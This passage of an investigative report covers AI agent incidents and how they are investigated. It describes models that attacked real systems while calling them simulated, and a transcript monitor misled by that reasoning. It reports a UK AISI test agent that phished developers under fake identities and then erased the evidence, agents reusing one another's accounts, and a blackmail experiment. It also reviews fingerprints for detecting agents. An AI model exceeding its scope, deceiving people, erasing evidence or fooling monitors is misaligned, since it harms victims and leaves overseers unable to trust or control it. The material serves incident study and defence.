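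The same reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested, which was built on another Claude model and reviews transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged only around 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The monitor would have caught the internal research model's incident, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it in its reasoning. Investigators therefore have good reason to read a transcript both with and without the reasoning.

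A hostile operator could exploit this weakness. The spies who used Claude Code in 2025 told it that they were testing clients' defences. A similar story about a drill, placed in the first prompt, could lead a model to reason about harmless exercises throughout the transcript, and a monitor might be misled.

### Asking the model in the middle of its work

Anthropic's next method was to cut a transcript off at some point, add a question from a human, and let the model answer as if someone had interrupted it. Anthropic could then ask the same question at many points and see how the answers changed.

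Anthropic asked at different points in the run whether Mythos 5's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged the possibility. The share fell to around 15% by about action 250 of nearly 1,900 and was close to zero when the model published the package. It then jumped to about 40% after the software summarized the conversation for the second time. Evidence that the internet was real only grew stronger during the run, so it doesn't explain the decline. A likely cause is the text the model had accumulated about a simulation, some of which a summary would drop.

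The answers also depended on who the model was told would read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of those it was told were private notes. In one exchange, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it replied that the figure had been "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. When challenged in this way after admitting some risk, the model withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

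Opus 4.7, by contrast, agreed in 89% of replies that it was dealing with a real company, and in 75% it also claimed to be authorised to enter the company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it had no authorisation.

Anthropic warns that a change in wording can change the answer, which matters for the last result because the second question came close to suggesting its own answer. The concession shows that the model could work out from what it had already read that it lacked permission, and that it had not done so until someone asked. Because of that wording, the concession doesn't show that the model had known this all along.

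### Changing the evidence

Resampling does not require the model to explain itself. Anthropic's experiments worked roughly as follows:

1. Choose a point in the transcript, usually just before a harmful act.
2. Change one thing the model has read or written, such as a tool result or a message from the user.
3. Run the model from there many times, for a single turn or for several. In the longer runs, another Claude model makes up the results of the tool calls.
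4. Have a model grade whether the harmful act happened, and compare the rate with that of the unchanged transcript.

The main results were:

| Model | Change to the transcript | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the upload | It left its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without them |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route, though 22% of runs looked for a simulated way to do it |
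| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | It stopped in 90% of runs, up from 0% |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with an invented one | It backed off in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It backed off in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was years old | It acted on the real site in 67% of runs, compared with 69% |
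| Opus 4.7 | Added a banner on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a note from the user forbidding access | 0% |

The added signs changed what Mythos 5 wrote far more than what it did. When it was about to commit to the upload, it wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead just as often. In one run it concluded that it was looking at the real package index or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless". Its stated belief in a simulation in the original transcript therefore probably did not decide whether it acted. Only a flat statement that the host was real reliably changed what it did.

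The reminder about scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, in 55% after one further turn of the model's own work, and in 40% after three. A prohibition at the start of a 30-hour run may have very little influence by the end, but an investigator who finds it in the transcript might assume the model took it into account throughout.

**The internal research model.** In its first report, Anthropic had found this run somewhat reassuring because its newest model recognised that a company was real and stopped without being prompted. When Anthropic replayed the moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome was apparently luck.

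How lucky this was depends on whether each stretch of ten actions gave the model a fresh chance of stopping, which the experiment did not measure. With a fresh 5.5% chance each time, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and within 500 actions about 94% of the time. If a model that fails to stop once is likely to go on failing, it could continue indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

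**Opus 4.7** already accepted that its target was real, so further evidence of this made no difference, but signs that it lacked permission made it act on the real site less often. The published percentages fit 48 re-runs of each version of the transcript. If there were 48, the model acted on the real site in 33 runs with the original transcript, 32 with the company record and 11 with the banner. A difference of one run could easily be chance, but a difference of 22 is very unlikely to be. With the banner, nearly all the remaining activity was reading pages and data.

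This is the best evidence in the four cases that an omission by people mattered. Opus 4.7 chose to attack the real company without being told to, but one sentence from the user about what was off limits would very probably have prevented it.

Anthropic did not resample the run by the early version of Opus 4.6, because it found the incident late and the model was old. The model had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it another machine's network address. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but a fault in the test software blocked the command. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a stranger's machine. An experiment on the internal research model suggests how much being unable to end the run may have mattered. When Anthropic added an instruction that allowed the research model to abandon a broken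 task without penalty, the model quit within four turns in every run that started from the moment its target went down.

### Putting other models in the same position

Anthropic also replayed the transcripts with models that had not been involved. If every model attacks when started from the same point, the situation is probably the cause, but if only one does, the cause is probably something about that model.

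In single-turn re-runs from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its upload, it held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back every time. Mythos 5 itself seems to have been a large part of the cause. In re-runs from the point where the internal research model began attacking its target's neighbours, that model, Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 all almost never held back. That attack looks more like a product of the situation, including the long stretch of reasoning about a simulated internet that all three models had in their context.

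A model in such a test starts from another model's decisions, so the result doesn't show whether it would have reached that point by itself. Anthropic therefore also built simulated exercises that its models played from the beginning, while an automated tester tried to bring out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In all the runs with severe harm, the models had described their surroundings, or at least the people in them, as fake. They were right this time because the exercises were simulated, so the result is hard to apply to the real internet.

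### Looking inside the model

Last, Anthropic examined Mythos 5's activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text, to find out whether it had doubts that it did not write down. One tool describes activations in sentences, and another measures how closely they resemble the pattern that usually comes before a given word.

There were hints that Mythos 5 may have suspected its environment was real. Its reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of those (19%) the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real. The second tool found patterns associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" somewhat more often where the model was calling its environment simulated (11.6%) than in comparable text (8.2%).

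Each result is weak evidence on its own, because the first tool can invent things and the second reduces a complicated state to a score for one word. In 103 of its 2,430 answers, the first tool described the model as rationalising, for example as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic notes that the model was writing out an argument at the time that its environment was simulated, so the tool may just have been describing the text.

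### What a re-run can show about instructions

A transcript shows that an instruction came before an act, and a re-run can show whether the instruction made the act more likely. Suppose investigators had the transcript from the invented case in which an official wanted a neighbouring ministry's gas price and the official's agent broke into a consultancy. The operator instructions included "use any available tool". The investigators run the model from the start 100 times with that phrase and 100 times without it. If the agent breaks in 70 times with the phrase and 66 times without it, the phrase made little or no difference. If it breaks in 70 times with the phrase and 5 times without it, the phrase was a main cause.

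Re-running the record is the closest thing to a causal test in the cases so far, but finding what caused an act doesn't show whether a person directed it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate harmful acts by models, cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who were about to delete it. The prompt told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Removing that line cut the rate of blackmail from 86% to 18%. The line caused most of the blackmail but did not ask for it, so the model still chose the method.

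If the official had written "break into the consultancy" and the model would have done so anyway, deleting the order would barely change the rate of break-ins in re-runs, but the official would still have directed the break-in. A re-run therefore can't clear a person whose order is in the transcript. It is most useful when the human text is vague and investigators need to know how much it contributed.

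The experiments are also easy to get wrong. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of resampling, found that a hint could still influence a model's reasoning after the researchers had removed it, because its effects had already spread through the text. Deleting an operator's instruction from the middle of a transcript may therefore leave much of its influence, so it is safer to rerun the model from a point before it read the instruction. The study also found that artificial edits to a model's reasoning had small and unstable effects compared with resampling the reasoning and keeping versions with the desired property.

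That is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's experiments on the internal research model's reasoning. A statement that the target was real stopped the model in every run, but even a neutral statement raised the stopping rate from 5.5% to 14%, so some of the effect may have come from the interruption itself. The warning-shot essay lists similar traps, such as an edit that changes more than the investigator intended, or two causes that each seem harmless because either alone is enough to produce the act.

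Absolute rates are less reliable than comparisons. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 left its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs. Another experiment started from the same point in the transcript but covered only the next turn, and Mythos 5 proceeded with its plan in about 77% of those re-runs. The two experiments counted slightly different things, and models graded both. Anthropic has the most confidence in comparisons between versions of a transcript, because a grader's errors should affect both versions about equally.

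Even so, Anthropic generally trusts a model's written reasoning and answers more than resampling, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. That preference is odd, since reading the reasoning in July led the company to the conclusion it had to withdraw. It makes more sense if researchers read the reasoning to find possible explanations and then use resampling to test them. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same kind of investigation, accepts that nobody has independent knowledge of why a model acted, so it relies on several separate experiments whose results agree.

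### Who can repeat the experiment

Resampling requires the version of the model that acted and the full transcript, with copies of the files the agent was working on. It also requires a realistic substitute for whatever the agent was connected to, because investigators can't attack the victim again. Anthropic had all three, though its simulated tool results were only approximate.

Few others would be able to re-run the record in this way. In the Rathbun case, no outsider has the transcript or knows which model wrote the attack. If an agent ran on a downloadable model, a victim's government could in principle do the re-runs, but it would first have to seize the operator's records. With a commercial model, normally only the developer can run a retired or unreleased version. A government that accused a foreign company's agent would then have to rely on the company's own experiments.

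Outside investigators could narrow that gap. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder. In July, Anthropic was discussing a review that would give METR all the transcripts and let it run the models involved. By September the two had signed an initial eight-week agreement that allowed employees to share confidential information. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December 2026.

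METR's other work on Anthropic suggests how much will depend on the terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In the same month, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). The deeper access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns the speed of research and not the incidents, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redaction, but readers could not check the evidence.

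## The UK AI Security Institute's test agents: acts that no instruction asked for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the operator in its own incident of July 2026. It wrote the agents' instructions and recorded what they did, but Anthropic and OpenAI had developed the models. Over four days, a few of the agents tried to trick real software developers into accepting or running malicious code. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on August 4, nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. An error in some of the prompts had also led agents to believe that they could not finish the task within its limits. An investigator therefore has to decide how far a missing prohibition, or a task that looks impossible, counts as human direction.

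### What the agents did

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent hunts for a hidden flag. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. The institute then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

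| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned acts | Unsanctioned acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

An act counted as unsanctioned if it took place on the live internet and went beyond the scope of the test. The total of 19 overstates the number of separate decisions, because most of the acts were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

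That agent had searched GitHub for words connected with its exercise and found a stranger's project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent linked the project to the exercise because the developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records. The agent proposed a code change with hidden malware, vouched for the change from a second account, and emailed developers under invented names. Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, found the malware and warned the developer, who rejected the change. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

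Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with AI agents, and that the replies from both accounts made him doubt his own finding. The evidence he had suggested a human criminal with an accomplice.

### What the instructions left out

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the institute's own staff, published the standing instructions. They told the agent it was in a hacking competition, asked it to find the flag, and encouraged it to try other methods if the first failed. The task named three simulated networks as targets and put a few internal systems off limits. The institute acknowledges that it did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). It had not been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to respect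 people's intentions, needed such instructions.

Naming the targets of a security test largely implies that other systems are off limits. Someone who hires a tester to break into three networks does not expect to have to add that strangers' projects are out of bounds. Mythos 5 could apparently infer this rule too. When the institute later asked whether the developer was real, about 17% of the model's answers argued that the developer could not be, because a genuine exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider.

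Under the definition used here, the model chose the target and the method on its own initiative. Internet access let the agent reach strangers, but nobody at the institute picked a target. Willison (2026) found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets, whereas the institute wrote that it had not anticipated acts of this severity. If Willison is right, the institute bears more of the responsibility, but expecting that an agent might attack someone is still different from asking it to.

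A government could exploit that difference by running the model many times. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. If each run independently had that chance, an operator who started 20 runs would have a 99% chance of at least one such act (1 − 0.79²⁰) without asking for it. No transcript would contain an order, so the evidence of intent would be the number of runs, the missing safeguards, and anything that showed the operator knew the odds. The operator would have little control over who the victim was, though, unless the goal left only a few candidates.

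In the case of the impossible task, SC Media reports that some agents on the harder range received the prompt for the easier one. UK AISI says this led agents to believe, wrongly, that any solution would require them to go beyond the intended scope. If the institute had known this, asking for the flag would have been close to asking the agents to break the limits, much as asking for a ministry's secret price is close to asking for theft. It did not know, so the error put pressure on the agents, though nobody wanted the attack. Whether a person directed such an act depends on what they knew when writing the prompt, which an agent's transcript rarely shows. An investigator would need drafts, emails, and the results of any earlier check that the task had a solution.

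The error also can't be the whole cause, because agents did the same in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. Comparing runs with and without the error would show how much it contributed. If Mythos 5 had gone out of bounds in 6 of 15 runs with the wrong prompt and in 3 of 28 with the right one (invented figures), the error would have nearly quadrupled the risk.

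If silence and a hopeless task had amounted to an order, most of the models would probably have followed it, but five of the seven did not. But a model may also hold back because it can't carry out the attack. In the institute's later simulations, Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short mainly because of practical obstacles, such as failing to get an email account. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

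### Gaps in the record

In August, the institute had only summaries of Mythos 5's reasoning, written by a smaller Anthropic model. Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, notes that Anthropic, by contrast, had the full text of the reasoning in its own incidents. The summaries still contain evidence of intent. In a passage that Willison reproduces, the agent planned to delay the second account's endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". This shows that the agent meant to mislead its readers, but not whether it thought they were real people.

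At one point, the summary contained a refusal to help with social engineering and account compromise, and then resumed. The institute attributes the refusal to the summarising model, though a reader could easily conclude that Mythos 5 had recognised its plan was wrong and carried on regardless. According to The Record, the institute took the refusal as support for the view that the underlying reasoning was deceptive. That inference looks weak, because when Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident, refusals appeared in 15% to 45% of the summarised transcripts, depending on the model. A refusal may show only that something in the reasoning resembled an attack plan, which is ordinary in a hacking exercise.

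After Demir's warning, the agent rewrote its code's history to remove the malware, claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing, and considered continuing under a new identity. Anyone who opened the page afterwards would have found harmless code and a student making accusations. This cover-up does not show whether a human ordered the attack, because a human attacker would also want the malware gone. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to consider whether agents need write access to systems that may later serve as evidence, and to keep logs that agents cannot alter. GitHub and the institute later removed what the agent had left behind, which protects other users but takes the evidence out of public view.

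Mythos 5 also made a less obvious alteration in its own notes. When its run grew too long, it summarised its work so far and continued from the summary, which called the real developers "personas". This was a guess, but the agent had now recorded it as fact in its main account of its earlier work. An investigator who started reading at the summary would find the claim without the reasoning behind it.

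The runs were supposed to be separate, but agents in different runs found one another through GitHub. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Such a chain is harder to follow than one between an OpenClaw agent and its subagent, because an index links the two OpenClaw sessions, while only a public website connected these runs.

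Suppose an agent in one run creates an account on Saturday and leaves the login in a note on a web page, and on Monday an agent in another run uses it to attack a foreign ministry's software project. GitHub's records show one user. The second transcript shows an agent finding the login and using it, with no human request for the attack. Only the first transcript shows that another agent wrote the note. The institute could connect the two runs because it held all the transcripts. If the runs had belonged to different organisations, neither would have had both transcripts. Anyone else who found the note could also have used the account.

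The shared accounts also mean that the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, so the 21% is an uncertain guide to how often the model would do this without help from earlier runs.

### Telling the model that the target is real

In October, the institute re-ran the incident, much as Anthropic had with its own. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the work, and Järviniemi and colleagues give the details. This time the researchers had the models' full reasoning. They started from the summary Mythos 5 had written just before it submitted the malicious change, and replaced words such as "personas" with neutral ones. A simulator generated the result of every action, so nothing reached the internet.

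They then added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the developer's account was older than the exercise, that only a coincidence of names connected it with the task, that the developers were not authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people. In separate runs, they asked the model questions instead of letting it continue.

The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its behaviour. With about four of them, it answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting those in which it only prepared further steps. According to one clarification, the attack could not lead to the flag, so continuing would not have served the task. When the researchers also added a section ordering the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.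 With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

The edited summary still contained the agent's own ranked list of next steps, most of which continued the attack. Mythos 5 was reading a plan to attack alongside facts that ruled it out, and the experiment does not show whether the model would have continued the attack without the plan. A plan that an agent writes for itself can apparently work much like a standing instruction, even if no person has read it. The researchers also point out that limits on scope usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model may give them more weight.

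Järviniemi and colleagues reached much the same conclusion as Anthropic had about its own incidents, and called the pattern motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. The most common, in about 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the developer was simulated.

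Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the developer simulated as the attack went on. New evidence does not seem to explain the change. A model graded the tool results in the 25 runs with all the clarifications, and found evidence against a link with the exercise in 18 runs and evidence for a link in only 1. This makes an honest mistake about the target a less convincing explanation for the attack.

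Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between answers and behaviour. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear for just three models.

### What the agent understood

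The institute wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. According to SC Media, the agent's reasoning suggested at some points that it may have recognised it was operating in the real world, and at others that it believed it was still in the test environment.

The October experiments made a simple misunderstanding a less likely explanation, but they did not establish what the agent believed in July. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that they relied on the models' own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify. They also studied only hacking exercises and had too little information about Anthropic's training to be confident about the cause.

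Anthropic's position hardened between August and October. In its first statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the company called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. On October 23, it published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which examines the main run and the eight others. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

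The verdict is more credible because it embarrasses Anthropic. But misleading a character in an exercise is not dishonest in the usual sense, so the label fits best if the agent had good reason to know that the developer was real. The replays support the view that it had good reason, but they do not show that it knew.

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malware to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behave better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two competing explanations as improved training and awareness of being tested.

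However, the newer Anthropic models suspected that the exercise was a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. The institute therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to training. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its actions were fabricated.

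## A proposed list of behavioural signs, checked against the incidents

The UK institute, Anthropic and OpenAI could look up what they had told their agents, but a victim usually has only the agent's behaviour to go on. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues, working through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, proposed three kinds of sign for telling an AI system that operates on its own from one that a person is misusing: the timing of its acts, the decisions it makes and the output it produces. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 18 days after the proposal appeared, so incidents since then can serve as a first test of it.

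### What the signs should show

Bollinger and colleagues adapt a formula from research on evaluating AI systems, p(v | π, θ). This is the probability of a behaviour, v, given the circumstances an observer can see, π, and the hidden properties of the system, θ. Backing up data during office hours is routine, but the same backup sent to an outside server at 3 a.m. is suspicious, because π has changed. A researcher can hold θ fixed and vary π, as Anthropic did when it re-ran its transcripts with small edits, but a defender sees one behaviour in one set of circumstances and has to guess θ.

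For an investigator, the two main candidates for θ are that the system is acting on its own or that it is carrying out a person's wishes. The likelihood ratio is the probability of v under one divided by its probability under the other. Bollinger and colleagues do not put numbers on these probabilities, but they describe what they would expect to see.

According to the proposed list, an autonomous system would work without breaks or at machine speed, while a person directing one would give a command, wait for the result and give another. The system would also make decisions that are efficient but seem odd to a human. At a firewall, it might work out a valid login where a human attacker would look for a way around. It would also tend to do too much. A person falsifying a financial record would change a few numbers, but an autonomous system might rewrite the database's entire history.

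### Three experts' ratings

Of the paper's 14 interviews, three tested these signs. The experts were a cybersecurity practitioner, a researcher who models security threats, and an AI safety researcher. Bollinger and colleagues then rated each kind of sign:

| Kind of sign | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Low | An AI system can easily imitate human timing |
| Decisions | Medium | Single steps look alike, but a whole chain of them may not |
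| Output | High | Agents do far more than the task needs, or use great skill for a small aim |

All three experts doubted that timing is a reliable sign. The practitioner recalled that defenders looked for traffic without jitter, the small irregularities of ordinary activity, until attackers began to randomise their timing. The threat researcher expected a rogue AI to stop work at night, as a person would. The safety researcher thought an agent might not need to imitate anyone, because without a deadline it could work through a task at an ordinary pace with no intent to deceive. In the UK institute's incident, a Mythos 5 agent planned to delay an endorsement so that two accounts would look independent, which supports the threat researcher's view.

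The experts saw almost no difference in single decisions, such as how to respond to a blocked connection. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this view. In a passage that Schneier quotes, the company wrote that the agent, once inside, "followed a standard escalation shape", meaning it widened its access in the order attackers usually do.

The experts did expect two differences across a whole attack. Human attackers usually depend on others, for example by buying stolen logins, whereas a rogue AI could do everything itself. A rogue AI might also do something no rational attacker would. The safety researcher had seen an AI try to submit fabricated research to an open-source project, and suspected the first rogue systems would behave strangely, perhaps by replaying patterns from their training data.

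They trusted output most. The practitioner explained that a person disguising malicious code might scramble one function and rename a few variables, because people do the minimum that works, while an agent might scramble the entire codebase. The practitioner also imagined an AI using state-level hacking skills to pursue something insignificant, and the safety researcher agreed that such a mismatch should count as an anomaly.

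Bollinger and colleagues' "High" rating is based on how reliably an analyst could detect the trace and how likely a capable agent would be to mask it. It doesn't measure how often the same trace appears when a person is in charge, which is also needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

Nobody could have measured that in June. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that there was then no confirmed, well-documented case of a fully autonomous AI carrying out a rogue attack, and that three interviews are a small sample. The practitioner added that the teams who respond to break-ins don't record whether an attacker used AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack.

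A software engineer, interviewed for another part of the paper, rejected the whole approach. Agents increasingly use the same devices, interfaces and access channels as people, so the engineer predicted that "it will be futile to try and determine the differences between them" and advised treating agents as human actors and monitoring them the same way. That is sensible for a company trying to stop a break-in, but it doesn't help a government decide who was responsible.

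### The signs in each case

The next table applies the list to the cases from 2025 and 2026, using all the information now public, including findings from transcripts that the victims did not have. Timing counts as present if the activity was faster or lasted longer than a person could manage. Decisions count as present if the agent did something a human attacker would be unlikely to do. The two output signs have separate columns because they give different results.

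| Case | Who chose the target | Timing | Decisions | Output: more than needed | Output: great skill, small aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code espionage | People | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Moltbook | Unknown | Present in some accounts | Unknown | Unknown | Absent |
| Rathbun | Probably the model | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Hugging Face | Models | Present | Present | Present | Present |
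| ROME | Probably the model | Unknown | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Models | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| UK AISI | Models | Unknown | Present | Present | Present |

Some of these judgements could go the other way. The table has "absent" under decisions for Rathbun because people also write angry posts about those who reject their work, and for ROME because human criminals also mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. On Moltbook, the agents' owners may have asked for every one of the thousands of comments the agents posted, so nobody can tell whether the agents did more than they needed to.

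The timing sign appeared whoever picked the victims, and doing more than needed doesn't separate people from models either. In the espionage campaign, Anthropic found that Claude catalogued hundreds of services on the targets' networks and documented every stage of the attacks in organised files. The practitioner's reasoning explains why a person working by hand does the minimum, but extra work takes little effort for a person with an agent, who may be glad to have it. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's related point that agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test, which applies whoever the attacker is. Thoroughness is therefore good evidence that a machine did the work, but it does little to show that the machine chose it.

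Great skill used for a small aim is a more promising sign, because it is the only output sign missing from the espionage campaign. Those spies targeted government agencies and large technology companies, which are worth the effort. By contrast, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test would grade them. But the comparison includes only one human-directed campaign. Even if half of all such campaigns showed the sign, there would be a 50% chance that this one didn't.

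All the cases with the sign were also hacking exercises in which people had given capable models a trivial goal and switched off safeguards, so the sign may reflect those conditions. It is absent in the ROME and Rathbun cases, even though the model probably chose the target there as well. It may also become less reliable as capable agents get cheaper, since a person with a petty grudge could direct one against a school or a former employer and produce the same mismatch.

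Victims also have trouble seeing this sign, because they have to know the aim before they can judge whether it was small. Hugging Face could guess the aim from the five datasets the agents opened, but the developer whom the UK institute's agent attacked had no such clue.

Sometimes the aim of an attack is visible from outside. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI incidents by two criminologists at Georgetown University, describes attempted attacks on public data providers that the research lab Transluce uncovered. In one, a security service blocked an agent from downloading a dataset from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Minutes later the agent probed the institute's site for a weakness, then fetched the same file from one of the institute's test servers. Because the file was public, a foreign spy would have had little reason to attack a government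 body for it, though an impatient user might have let an agent try.

### Where the signs also fit a human-directed campaign

After the Hugging Face intrusion, security chiefs compiled their own list of signs that an attack is AI-driven. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) gives these as parallel execution, repeated actions, invented log entries and non-human attack paths. The espionage campaign showed at least the parallel execution, and Claude also invented results, such as logins that did not work. Someone applying the list to that campaign would be right that AI was doing the hacking but could wrongly conclude that nobody had ordered it.

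A lack of outside help is no better as a sign that an AI acted on its own initiative. Claude harvested logins inside the victims' networks and tested them itself, so investigators looking for a purchase on a criminal marketplace might have found none. The clearer sign of human involvement came later, when the group apparently passed its access to other teams. A victim that watched the intruder for a few more weeks might have noticed the handover.

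The signs detect a model's choices fairly well, but these are usually choices of method. The experts more or less anticipated this, and the safety researcher expected many incidents in which a person assigns a broad task and the agent carries it out by methods that nobody prompted or authorised. It would be a mistake to treat a sign of that kind as evidence about who chose the target.

The ratings are also based on an AI system trying to pass for a person, not a government trying to make its own attack look like a malfunction. A government could leave the agent running all night, or tell it to collect far more than it needs, with almost no effort. Faking a small aim is harder, because the attackers would have to give up whatever they came for or hide the theft among trivial ones.

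Lemieux and Abouzeid avoid part of the problem by separately rating, for each of 18 incidents, their confidence that an autonomous agent performed the acts and their confidence about why. For Hugging Face, Anthropic's four incidents and the UK institute's, they rate the first as high and the second as only medium. For the Rathbun post, they rate both as low. They note that Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September, but its finding that Claude had acted did not. The three kinds of sign mostly bear on the first rating. The study left out human-directed misuse, so it can't show how well any sign separates models from people.

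### Fingerprints of the agent software

Agents leave technical traces that differ from people's, which is evidence against the engineer's view that the search is futile. For *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), Kang, Jeong and colleagues built a website with small tasks, such as finding a button that appears only when the mouse passes over it. They sent six web agents through it 30 times each, along with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers, programs that copy pages automatically. The site recorded the timing of requests, technical details of each connection, and mouse and keyboard activity. A classifier trained on these records identified the agents and people with 100% accuracy. Timing alone gave 85.7% accuracy across all visitors, including the crawlers, and was least accurate at recognising people.

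In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang and colleagues gave every agent the same instructions, down to the order of the pages, so the differences came from the software and where it ran. The paper therefore does not show who directed an agent. An agent sent by its owner to steal a document could move the mouse in exactly the same way as one that decided to steal it on its own. *FP-Agent* (2026), which distinguishes seven browsing agents, describes its method as working "regardless of intent".

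Researchers can also identify which model is running an agent from its behaviour. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through the same browser software on shopping and research tasks, then trained a classifier on their clicks, scrolls and pauses. It scored 96% on the easiest model to identify and 45% on the hardest, compared with about 7% for guessing. Pauses were the most useful clue, so timing is one of the best signs for identifying a model, even though it is the weakest of Bollinger and colleagues' signs. Adding random delays lowered the classifier's score until the researchers retrained it on delayed sessions. A classifier trained on one browser software did little better than guessing on another.

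A fingerprint could still save an investigation a lot of time by showing which developer to ask for records. Hugging Face didn't know which developer to ask in mid-July. Existing fingerprints probably would not have helped, because they come from agents browsing web pages and most of the attackers ran on an unreleased model. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether a classifier could recognise that a model was new to it, and for most models the results were better than chance but far from reliable.

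Correctly identifying the model behind an attack can still suggest the wrong country. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a perfect fingerprint would have identified Claude, an American company's model, but Anthropic says the people choosing the victims worked for a group sponsored by China.
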